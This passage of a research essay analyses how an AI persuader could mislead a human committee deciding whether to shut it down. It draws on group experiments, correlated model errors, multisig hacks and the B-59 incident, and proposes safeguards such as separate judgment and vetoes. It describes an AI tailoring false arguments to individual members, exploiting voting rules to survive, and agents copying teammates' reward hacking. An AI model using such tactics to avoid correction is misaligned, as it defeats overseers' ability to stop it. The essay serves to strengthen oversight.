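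The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they did change where some of the money went. In the second of the paper's two studies, the share going to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower in groups whose facilitator followed a list of principles for good discussion than in groups without a facilitator, and 3.8 points lower in groups whose facilitator mainly summarized.

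In the transcripts, the facilitators often seem to have repeated the split that one member proposed, which could make an unusual suggestion look like a starting point for everyone. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. If it is replicated, an organization could not detect this kind of influence by checking whether members agreed more or less than usual.

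Members might not notice it either. Participants preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although the balance of who spoke hardly changed. In the groups with the summarizing facilitator, the AI wrote more words than the three people combined. An AI system whose future is under discussion should not write the minutes, even if its summaries seem fair and the members like them.

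People may not know that an AI is present. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, placed AI agents in three-member online groups without telling the other participants. Afterwards, 786 people judged whether their teammates were human. They labelled 32% of the AI agents and 28% of the humans as AI, which is no better than guessing. Software could use the messages to distinguish the AI agents from the humans with high accuracy.

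Colleagues who know one another are harder to imitate than anonymous strangers. But a committee that meets by text, or takes evidence from outsiders online, could mistake messages the persuader sends under several names for independent support.

### One AI talking to every member

In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026), an AI talked privately to every member of a group, which then succeeded or failed as a whole. This setup is closer to a committee facing one persuader.

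The experiment's 1,283 participants normally played in groups of five. In each of five rounds, every player received ten tokens and chose how many to contribute towards preventing an imaginary flood. A group of five needed 30 tokens in total. If it reached that number, the players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they had an 80% chance of losing everything they had kept. Each player made an initial choice, chatted with the AI for at least 30 seconds, then made a final choice. In some groups the AI encouraged generous contributions, and in others it supplied excuses for contributing less.

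The AI that encouraged generosity raised contributions and helped more groups reach the target, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. The AI that encouraged selfishness had a larger and much longer-lasting effect in the opposite direction. It worked best when it adapted its arguments to each player's attitude to sharing, which the researchers had measured beforehand.

Part of this difference may come from the rule for success. If all five players plan to contribute six tokens, an AI can make the group fail by changing only one player's mind. To rescue a group whose members plan to contribute four each, it needs ten more tokens and will probably have to persuade several players. A committee that needs five approvals to shut a system down has the same asymmetry. But the rule can't explain the whole difference, because average contributions also changed more when the AI encouraged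 selfishness.

Small shifts in the same direction can change the outcome of this game. A group whose members plan to contribute an average of 6.4 tokens will have 32, which is enough. If the AI persuades each member to contribute half a token less, the total falls to 29.5 and the group fails. Such small shifts usually don't change a vote, because a member who becomes slightly less worried still votes the same way unless she was already close to switching. Committees that average their members' risk scores before deciding would be more exposed to small shifts.

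Players also had an incentive to go along with the selfish AI, since those who contributed less could keep more for themselves. Members of a shutdown committee may have a similar incentive if their bonuses or their colleagues' jobs depend on keeping the system running. The experiment gives reason to fear that such members would be easier to persuade, particularly if the persuader knew what each stood to lose.

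### How far this is from a shutdown decision

None of these experiments had a committee vote on whether to stop an AI that was arguing for its own survival. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that AI systems with bad objectives could influence the people who audit them, but their experiments were about policies and charity. The flood game had a persuader and a group but no votes, and nobody had to find out whether a claim was true.

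In most of the group experiments, the machine was an adviser with no aim of its own, and its mistakes came from bad data, ordinary limitations or the researchers' design. These experiments therefore measure how a group copes with an adviser that errs, and probably understate what a system could do if it chose its errors and defended them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes a more relevant case, an AI that had to argue for a fixed answer whether or not it was true, was free to lie, and could not change sides. But the AI spoke to people one at a time, and they did not have to reach a decision together.

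The participants were mostly students and paid online workers, and little depended on their answers. Chiang's participants earned 40 cents for each correct prediction. People deciding whether to switch off a dangerous system would presumably try harder, but Baron's eyewitness experiment suggests that trying harder could make them rely more on others when the question is difficult.

Expertise may help less than hoped. The policy professionals in Coppock's study changed their opinions about as much as the online workers did. Skitka mentions a companion study at NASA in which two-person crews of pilots also made automation errors, but that study did not test pilots working alone, so it could not show whether the second pilot helped.

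Real committee members would have some advantages over these participants. They could have weeks to prepare, access to logs and the right to call outside experts, while most of the experiments allowed a few minutes for each decision. But the persuader might also have had much more time with them. An AI system that has worked with the members for a year may know which arguments each finds convincing, and the members may have come to trust it for good reasons.

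A direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could choose realistic cases in which they already know whether a system is safe, and have an AI argue to committees for approval every time. Some committees would decide unanimously and others by majority, while other participants would judge the same cases alone. The most useful result would be how often every member of a committee approves an unsafe system, compared with how often everyone in an equally large group of people judging alone would approve it. Researchers would also have to include enough safe systems to see whether the committees that resisted the AI were judging well or just refusing everything.

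## Which differences among members reduce joint error

Two members who tend to err on different cases can protect a committee better than two whose errors are independent. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) showed this by extending Eckhardt and Lee's model to pairs of programs built by different methods. Eckhardt and Lee's formula for like members, the square of the average plus the variance, is a special case of the extended model.

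Let *a* be the chance that a particular case misleads one member and *b* the chance that it misleads the other. For any one case their errors are independent, so it misleads both with a chance of *a* × *b*. Over many cases:

**chance of misleading both = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b***

The covariance is the average of *a* × *b* minus the product of the two averages. It is positive if the cases that mislead one member also tend to mislead the other, and negative if they tend to leave the other unmoved.

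Suppose an AI system is unsafe, and a lawyer and an engineer must both approve before it can keep running. The persuader has two false arguments. The technical one has a 90% chance of misleading the lawyer and a 10% chance of misleading the engineer. For the legal one, the chances are reversed. If both members hear the same argument, and each argument comes up equally often, each member goes wrong half the time. If their errors were independent, both would go wrong 25% of the time. Instead, both go wrong only 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), whichever argument they hear. The difference is the covariance of their errors, −0.16. Two lawyers would both go wrong 41% of the time.

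The benefit of differences between members depends on both hearing the same argument. If the persuader can send each member a different argument, its chance of success depends on what it knows about them.

| How the persuader chooses | Chance of misleading both |
|---|---|
| One argument for both members | 9% |
| A random argument for each | 25% |
| Different arguments, without knowing who is the lawyer | 41% |
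| The technical argument for the lawyer, the legal one for the engineer | 81% |

A persuader who knows that the members differ, but not how, already does as well as it would by giving two lawyers an argument picked at random. A persuader who can fully tailor its messages does as well as it would by giving two lawyers the technical argument every time.

Giving both members a full record of what the persuader says stops it from privately tailoring its arguments, but it can still put the arguments aimed at each member into one document. Its success then depends on how members react when they catch a false argument. If they move on to the next one, each member is fooled unless they see through both arguments, and the persuader succeeds 83% of the time. If they reject the whole document, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. A committee whose members differ therefore has good reason to agree in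 advance that one proven falsehood is enough to refuse.

### What engineers found

Negative covariance is hard to find outside examples like this one. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report that Littlewood and Miller looked for it in two sets of experimental data. The covariance between the two universities was positive in Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. It was negative in the other set, but that comparison was rather contrived. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

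Differences among members can still help when the covariance is positive. Since (*a* − *b*)² is never negative, *a* × *b* is never more than the average of *a*² and *b*². A mixed pair therefore never does worse than the average of the two matched pairs. Littlewood and Miller also proved that when a system fails only if every component fails, and the available methods are otherwise equally good, spreading the components evenly among the methods is best. If a committee has five members from three equally reliable professions, and each member has a veto, this means dividing the seats 2, 2 and 1 rather than 3, 1 and 1.

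When Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes and took a majority vote, the trios were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, despite the correlated errors. But some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average improvement is not guaranteed for any particular committee.

Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether deliberate differences are worthwhile. Airbus used differently built programs in the flight controls of its A320. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the programming teams apart would have restricted their communication with the system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

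A member who differs from the others can also make a committee worse if she is much easier to mislead. Suppose a careful member falls for the technical argument 20% of the time and the legal one 10% of the time. If each argument is used half the time, two people like her would both go wrong 2.5% of the time. If her colleague instead falls for the technical argument 30% of the time and the legal one 90% of the time, both go wrong 7.5% of the time, even though their error rates have negative covariance across the two arguments.

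Under majority rule, differences among members can increase joint error even when all the members err equally often. Suppose a persuader has three arguments, uses each equally often, and gives every member the same one each time. Each of three members always falls for two of the three arguments. If they all fall for the same two, the committee goes wrong two-thirds of the time under any voting rule. If each member is immune to a different argument, every argument misleads exactly two members, so the persuader always wins under majority rule but never wins when the vote must be unanimous.

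### Differences between people

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies these ideas to deliberate attacks. It distinguishes simply making components different from choosing each one to be strongest against whatever is most likely to get past the others. The second approach requires knowing how each component tends to fail, and software designers rarely attempt it. An organization choosing committee members has the same difficulty because it needs to know each member's weaknesses, and the persuader may know them better than the organization does.

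Differences in **demographic background** seem to offer little protection even before the persuader adapts, since Coppock found that the same information moves very different groups in the same direction. An organization may have other good reasons to want a representative committee, but representativeness probably won't make the committee much harder to persuade.

Differences in **thinking style** may reduce joint error, but the evidence is weak. Chiang and colleagues examined this in their experiment on groups advised by the COMPAS program. Before joining a group, each participant judged eight defendants alone, which showed how a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge affected that person's predictions. The researchers counted a group as highly diverse only if every two members had opposite tendencies on at least one of these factors.

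The 13 highly diverse groups agreed with the program 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups. People working alone also agreed with it 60% of the time, so diversity seems to have removed the extra reliance that came with working in a group. Diversity did not make the groups reliably more accurate. Chiang and colleagues warn against overinterpreting this exploratory result, which rests on few groups and was one of many comparisons. Pairs could also meet the definition of "highly diverse" more easily than trios, so group size may explain part of the difference.

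A persuader can adapt to thinking style once it knows what it is, as the AI that encouraged selfishness did in the flood game.

**Subject knowledge** only partly protects against tailored arguments, because a persuader can avoid an expert's field, as it does with the lawyer and the engineer. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, general knowledge of an issue reduced the AI's lead over human persuaders only modestly. Expertise should help more when the persuader cannot change the subject. If a committee has decided beforehand that it will not approve a system without a satisfactory explanation of a gap in its logs, the persuader has to address the gap, and the member who understands logs will read the explanation.

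**Differences in starting opinions and thresholds of doubt** are harder for a persuader to overcome. It can give a sceptic its best argument, but it still has to move her further than anyone else. Under unanimity, most of the protection comes from the strictest member, and a wide spread of opinion among the others adds little. Under majority rule, the persuader may not need her vote, and it can exploit differences in how much proof the others require, as Chan and colleagues showed.

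**Incentives** can remain after a member hears a persuasive argument, because a persuader usually can't change what the member stands to gain or lose. A safety auditor whose reputation suffers if a bad system passes has a lasting reason to keep looking for faults. Unrelated interests also prevent a cascade in Caillaud and Tirole's model. But a persuader can exploit conflicting interests, as in the three-voter example from Castiglioni and colleagues. So it seems better for members to have different reasons to catch a dangerous system than for some to have a reason to let it pass.

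**Access to other evidence** should be the difference that stays most useful when the persuader tailors arguments to each member, provided the persuader can't alter that evidence. Aircraft carry instruments that estimate speed or altitude by different physical principles, so a disturbance to one may not affect another. A committee could similarly have one member read network records, another interview the system's users, and a third test a separate copy of the system. To mislead all three, the persuader would need a story that fits everything they find.

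Members may still fail to act on the evidence they have, however. The students in Skitka's simulated cockpit often followed instructions that their own instruments contradicted. Littlewood and colleagues warn that using different sensors in an aircraft reduces the chance that they fail together, but does not guarantee that the programs interpreting them will make different mistakes. Similarly, two members with separate records may still share a wrong idea of what a dangerous system would look like.

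These judgments draw on theory and on experiments designed for other purposes. None of the experiments measured whether members who differ fall for a persuader's case together less often than members who are alike.

### Whether diversity beats ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page published a well-known theorem in 2004 that seems to support choosing members for their differences, even if they are somewhat less skilled. In a computer simulation published with it, randomly chosen groups of problem solvers outperformed groups of the best individual solvers.

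In Hong and Page's model, a problem has many possible solutions, some better than others. Each solver starts from a given solution, looks for improvements in their own way, and stops when they can't find any more. In a group, when one member gets stuck, another continues from there, until nobody can improve the solution. Hong and Page assume that no individual always finds the best solution, but that for every lesser solution, somebody in the population can improve it. They also assume that one type of solver is better on average than all the others. They prove that, if the pool of candidates is large enough, a random group of a suitable size will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the pool's best individuals.

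An invented example shows why. Suppose a safety report has one flaw, which is equally likely to be in any of four chapters. The best inspectors all check the same three chapters, while ordinary inspectors each check one, chosen independently at random. Ten of the best inspectors find the flaw 75% of the time, the same as one alone. Ten ordinary inspectors find it 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰), although each alone would find it only 25% of the time.

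The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem has little mathematical content and that its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. A large enough random group cannot get stuck, because Hong and Page assume that somebody can improve any solution short of the best. The group of the best individuals consists of copies of one solver, because the pool is large enough to contain many. Thompson also argued that the random groups in the simulation did well because of their randomness and not their diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer disputed this last point in 2019.

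Thompson seems right that the theorem proves little, since it does not show that diverse groups generally beat able ones. The best choice is able people with different blind spots. In the example, two inspectors who each checked three chapters but skipped different ones would together find the flaw every time.

An organization that gives every candidate the same test and appoints the five highest scorers may get five people who miss the same things. It would do better to look at which cases each candidate got wrong and choose good candidates whose mistakes don't overlap.

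Hong and Page also assume that everyone recognizes an improvement when they see one. A persuader can prevent this by convincing the other members that a flaw one member found is harmless. This matters less if each member has a veto, because the one who found the flaw can still stop the system.

### How alike AI members are

Research on models' errors suggests that if an organization added AI systems from several companies to its committee, the blind spots of these able members would not differ as much as it might hope.

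*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had been guessing. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

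In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related. Each model was wrong on roughly a third of the pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while the number expected from independent errors was less than one. On 29 of those 51, they all gave the same wrong answer, and these made up 9% of the panel's unanimous verdicts. By the effective-number formula, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

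Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem of joint error. The most similar pair in Kohli's panel was one model from Anthropic and one from Google. By the same measure, panels of people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent members. But that comparison is biased in favor of people, because an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators.

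Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers to a question was better. They compared frontier models, the most capable from leading companies, with smaller models that anyone can download. The table gives results for the same 400 questions.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
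|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three frontier models (GPT, Claude and Grok) | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six frontier and five small models together | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models came from different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority was still the most accurate because they made so few errors. But on 300 safety questions, they were right only 71% of the time on average, and their majority was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the mixed panel's majority.

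The correlation between a frontier model's errors and a small model's was only 0.07. By the covariance formula, a typical frontier model and a typical small model would both be wrong about 5% of the time. This is roughly the same as for two frontier models, even though the small model alone is wrong three times as often as the frontier model. When both members must approve, a weak member whose errors are nearly uncorrelated with the other's can therefore be about as useful as a strong member that makes similar errors.

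That calculation comes from ordinary test questions, and a capable persuader might mislead the small model very easily. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI decision-maker's accuracy collapsed once most of its AI advisers argued for a wrong answer, and that more capable advisers generally misled it more.

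The voting rule matters for AI members as it does for people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models erred, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If any member could stop the system, a single correct model could block an error that a majority vote would let through. Such a committee would also raise many false alarms, since any of the 15 could object wrongly.

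An AI member may also resemble the persuader. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how similar two models are by how much more often they choose the same answer than two independent models of the same accuracy would:

**(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

The result is 0 for models that agree no more than independent ones would, and it rises as models become more alike. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable. They also had nine models mark, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 others. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger model from Meta right 67%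 of the time, although Meta's model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

This favoritism extended to similar models from other companies. An AI member that shares the persuader's misconceptions may therefore approve its false claims even when neither is trying to deceive.

### When AI members see each other's work

The comparisons so far mostly concern models that answer separately. Letting them deliberate can create new problems, even if the members differ.

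In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five AI agents discuss policy questions for 20 rounds. In one set-up, they removed all randomness, so that repeating a discussion gave exactly the same result. They then changed the wording or formatting of the question without changing its meaning. The discussions diverged, and the committees often reached different decisions. When the agents judged once without discussion, their decisions usually depended less on the wording.

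Mixing models made this instability worse in one case that Shimao and colleagues examined closely. The commercial models they used vary slightly from run to run. Differences between repeated discussions grew by a factor of about five between the third round and the last when the committee mixed models, compared with about one and a half when it used five copies of one model. Giving the agents in the mixed committee separate roles removed much of the increase, but separate roles made a committee of identical agents less stable.

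An unstable committee is not necessarily less accurate, and the experiment did not measure whether its decisions were good. But one approval from such a committee is weak evidence if a harmless rewording might have produced a refusal. An organization could run the same case several times with different wording and treat any refusal as a reason to stop and investigate.

Members can also pick up misconduct from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one automated test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report a task they could not complete properly. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those who could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

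If two agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, both would cheat about 0.5% of the time. But if the second agent sees the system accept the first agent's cheating, and then cheats 94% of the time, both cheat about 6.6% of the time (0.07 × 0.94). That is nearly as often as one agent alone, so a second agent who works from a shared record adds almost no protection in that situation.

When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left it in the record, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came before the system had accepted anything. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents copied a cheat when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, most agents copied it despite a warning.

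Most of these experiments used many copies of one model, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. One such member with a veto could protect a committee even if all the other members had copied each other. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did. An organization therefore can't identify the reliable member by its maker, and would have to test the models it plans to use while they can see each other's work.

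## Keeping members' information and votes separate

In Vaid's experiments, agents copied a teammate's cheating because they could see it in a shared record. The obvious remedy is to keep members apart. An organization can give them different evidence, control what they hear from each other, or have each member commit to a vote before learning how the others voted.

Any of these is possible without the others. Jurors who vote by secret ballot have still sat through the same trial. Two inspectors who visit different factories have seen different things, but one can phone the other and change her mind before either writes a report.

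In the running example, when all five members must approve, voting separately instead of following the first member cuts the persuader's chance from 50% to 29.5%. If each member also relies on her own source, so that a misleading case in one source doesn't make one in another more likely, the chance falls to 3.1%.

### Three signers, one display

Companies that hold cryptocurrency often keep it in a shared wallet, from which money can move only if several people sign. The exchange Bybit had one that needed at least three signers. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that in February 2025 attackers altered what those signers saw on the wallet's web interface. The signers thought they were approving a routine internal transfer, but they were handing over control of the wallet.

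The thieves took $1.46 billion, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, and the FBI attributed the theft to a group working for the North Korean government. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until thieves took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance, according to Security Buzz's *The Biggest Crypto Heist Ever Didn't Need a Single Stolen Key* (2026).

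According to Blockworks, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that all the signers had seen the same falsified display. No signer was disloyal, and there is no sign that they influenced each other. A fourth or fifth signer using the same interface would probably have approved too.

The signers did have another source, the small hardware device each used to sign. An investigator told Communications of the ACM that they approved without checking the full details on it. But *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that such devices don't show everything a user is agreeing to. This makes them a weak second source. Trail of Bits recommends checking each transaction again on a separate, secure computer, though it admits that it inferred some of Bybit's practices from outside.

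The altered interface worked normally except when Bybit was about to move money out of this wallet. The signers' long experience of an accurate display therefore could not help them detect the one time it was false. Similarly, an AI system's honest answers to routine questions would not be evidence that it would answer honestly before a vote on shutting it down.

### Two signers out of five

The trading platform Drift had a five-member Security Council, and any two members could approve a change to the platform's controls. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes how attackers linked to North Korea got two members to approve such a change.

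The attackers began in autumn 2025 by posing as a trading firm. Over several months they met Drift's staff at conferences, joined working sessions, helped fix minor problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They then induced two council members to sign transactions in advance. The signers thought the transactions were routine, according to TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist*. On 1 April 2026 the attackers used the signatures to take control of the platform and drained about $285 million in roughly 12 minutes.

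The other three council members are hardly mentioned in these accounts. Under a two-of-five rule, nobody needed to fool them or even ask them. A persuader facing such a rule can work on whichever two people are easiest to deceive, and the others' doubts don't affect the outcome.

Crowell & Moring suggests requiring a majority of signers, such as three of five. That would have forced Drift's attackers to deceive a third person, but Bybit required three signatures and lost five times as much. The firm also recommends a delay of 24 to 72 hours before an approval takes effect. The delay could help more, because it gives people who did not sign a chance to notice that something is wrong. TRM Labs reports that a reorganization of Drift's council five days before the theft had left it with no such delay.

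Friendly contact over many months can have the same effect as a shared display. It changes how everyone who has met the visitors reads their next request, even if the members never discuss the request. Crowell & Moring therefore also advises giving approvers complete, independently verified information, so that they don't have to rely on familiarity.

The visitors may not all have been lying. The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* reports that the people who met Drift's staff were intermediaries, not North Koreans. Michael Barnhart, an expert on North Korean hacking, said that sources close to the investigation believed two of three such people did not realize what they were involved in. If so, being good at spotting liars would not have helped a council member who met those two.

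Neither persuader was an AI. Both groups of attackers also tampered with software, so the thefts don't show how far persuasion alone would have got them. They are better evidence about the approval rules, which failed even though every signature was genuine. The attackers needed half a year, several people and a lot of travel to gain the trust of Drift's staff. An AI system that already works with its committee every day would have access to its members without a cover story.

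### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships surrounded the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

The crew all had the same misleading evidence. They could hear explosions beside the hull and could not reach Moscow, and men were fainting from the heat and bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered an officer to get the nuclear torpedo ready and shouted that the war might already have started. In the best-known version, which Peace News recounts, Savitsky could fire only if two other officers agreed, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

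The record does not clearly show that this was a success for unanimity. The story of the order comes from Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he says Savitsky controlled his anger and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov. Orlov doesn't mention a vote or a refusal. According to a 2002 report in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, Arkhipov stepped in to argue about the conditions for firing.

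Other accounts put the most dangerous moment later, after B-59 had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, gives the version it heard from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the same brigade. An American aircraft flew low over B-59 with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky thought this was an attack, called for an urgent dive and ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared. A signals officer and his equipment slowed him on the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

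Ketov was not on board. Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, who were, also remembered an order given on the surface, but neither they nor Orlov saw what happened on the tower. Peace News, citing the historian Serhii Plokhy, reports that both men also recalled an earlier order under water, so there may have been two narrow escapes.

Arkhipov did little to settle the matter. In a 1997 talk, he did not mention his own part, saying only that after a couple of minutes "it became clear" that the plane had fired past the boat. He was unhappy that a journalist had made the incident public. A draft report that the submarine commanders prepared in December 1962 did not mention any incident on B-59.

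The two versions support different safeguards. If Arkhipov refused under water, he had the same evidence as his captain but judged it better, and his veto made the difference. If he stopped the order on the tower, he had better evidence because he had stayed outside a little longer. In the 1997 talk, he said that if the boat had dived at once, nobody would have wondered whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or around it.

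Nobody was trying to persuade B-59's crew to fire, and the Americans who produced the misleading evidence would have been glad to correct it. The case is also famous because it ended well, so we can't use it to estimate how often a third officer in that position would have agreed with the other two.

### When people see each other's estimates

Experiments give a better idea of what happens when people learn one another's opinions. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions with numerical answers, such as how many murders Switzerland had in a year. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, some saw the average estimate of their group of 12, some saw every group member's estimate, and some saw no estimates from others.

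When people saw others' estimates, their own became more similar, but the groups as a whole did not become more accurate. The truth was more likely to fall near the edge of the group's estimates or outside them, and people became more confident.

Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and their answers are 80, 100 and 150. The average is 110. If they see each other's answers and all settle on 110, the average stays the same. But the person who answered 100 is now wrong, and an outsider who sees three identical answers may conclude that 110 is certain.

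Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola replied in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017) that the effect depends on who influences whom. They had 1,360 people make estimates online, mostly in networks of 40 where each person could see the average answer of the people they were connected to. Groups in which everybody had the same number of connections also converged, but their average became *more* accurate, because people whose first answers were far off tended to change them more than people whose first answers were good. Groups in which one person was connected to everyone else moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not this brought them closer to the truth.

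Becker and colleagues' result is encouraging for members who talk among themselves as equals, but less so when a persuader can address them all, because the persuader then has the central position. The improvement also depends on the people who are most wrong being the most willing to change their answers, and a persuader that is wrong on purpose won't change its answer at all.

Both experiments measured estimates, but a committee has to decide, so convergence is more dangerous when one refusal is enough to stop a system. Suppose five members put the risk from an AI system at 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 20%, and each will refuse if her figure is above 10%. The fifth member refuses, so the system stops. If they compare figures and all move to the average, 6.8%, nobody refuses, even though the group's average has not changed. If only the fifth member had noticed a real problem, the committee would then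 fail to stop a dangerous system.

### Second checks in hospitals

Hospitals have used a form of two-person rule for decades. Many require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. In an *independent double check*, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer.

Alain Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2020 and found too little evidence to say that double checking leads to fewer errors than single checking. Most of the studies that compared the two did not establish whether the second check was independent.

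Double checks are often not independent. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses in an Australian children's hospital give more than 5,000 doses. The hospital's rules required a double check for 3,563 of these, but only 36, or 1%, got an independent one. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse told the second something that could have influenced the check, such as the dose she had calculated. When double checking was required, it was not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check, perhaps because they did so when they had a specific reason for doubt. The study included too few independent checks to show how well those work.

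A small randomized trial that Alexander Douglass and colleagues published in 2018 was more favorable to double checks. Nurses treated a simulated patient with either a single or a double check, and the researchers planted two errors. Everyone in the double-check group caught a wrong vial, compared with 54% of those who checked alone. The other error, a wrong dose for the patient's weight, required nurses to question a number instead of reading a label. A third of the double-check group caught it, compared with 9% of those who checked alone, although that difference could have been chance.

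Even with no persuader working on them, hospital staff let the two checks merge into one, because they are busy and it is quicker and friendlier to tell a colleague what they think they've found. A shutdown committee should expect the same unless its procedure makes this difficult, for example by not showing a member any other assessment until she has submitted her own.

### Judging before hearing the machine

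Members can also keep their judgment separate from the machine's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements. In the usual one, a person receives an AI's advice and then decides. In the other, a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If the two agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges alone, decides.

The comparison used ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments on questions such as whether a patient had skin cancer, a video was fake or an offender would be arrested again. Berger and colleagues paired people who had judged the same cases without help and worked out what the procedure would have produced if they had used it.

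Separate judgment was more accurate in all ten sets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gain came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. The table shows how often each method was right in those cases.

| Who settled the disagreement | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, judging alone | 71% | 47% |

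People who received advice mostly stuck to their own view, whether or not it was right. The second person had no view to defend, so she sided with the AI much more often when it was right. She also sided with it more often when it was wrong, since a case that one person and the AI both get wrong may well be hard for anyone.

As a result, separate judgment was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. Separate judgment was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If those averages held, advice would be more accurate if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time.

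This is a serious problem if the AI is a persuader, because it will deliberately give the wrong answer when it matters. The procedure is a majority vote among two people and the AI, in which the second person votes only to break a tie. If the AI always gives the wrong answer, the result is right only if both people are right. Two people who are each independently right 80% of the time would then reach the right answer only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

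People who had no contact with the AI were the most accurate when it was wrong. They scored 17.2 points higher than the separate procedure, and so about five points higher than people who had received advice. A shutdown committee could therefore keep the separation but give the system no vote. Members would write down their conclusions from the logs and test results before hearing the system's explanation.

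This procedure has limits. A second person had to step in on between 22% and 49% of cases, which takes time and money. Separate judgment also requires people who can assess the material themselves. When people had to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, they were right 51% of the time without help, and some versions of explained AI advice did better than the procedure. A committee that can't make sense of a system's logs by itself will gain little from reading them alone.

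### Written votes before discussion

In the simplest procedure, members write down their votes and reasons before they talk to each other. This stops one member's opinion from shaping another's first judgment, but it does not reduce the persuader's own influence, because all the members may already have read the same false case.

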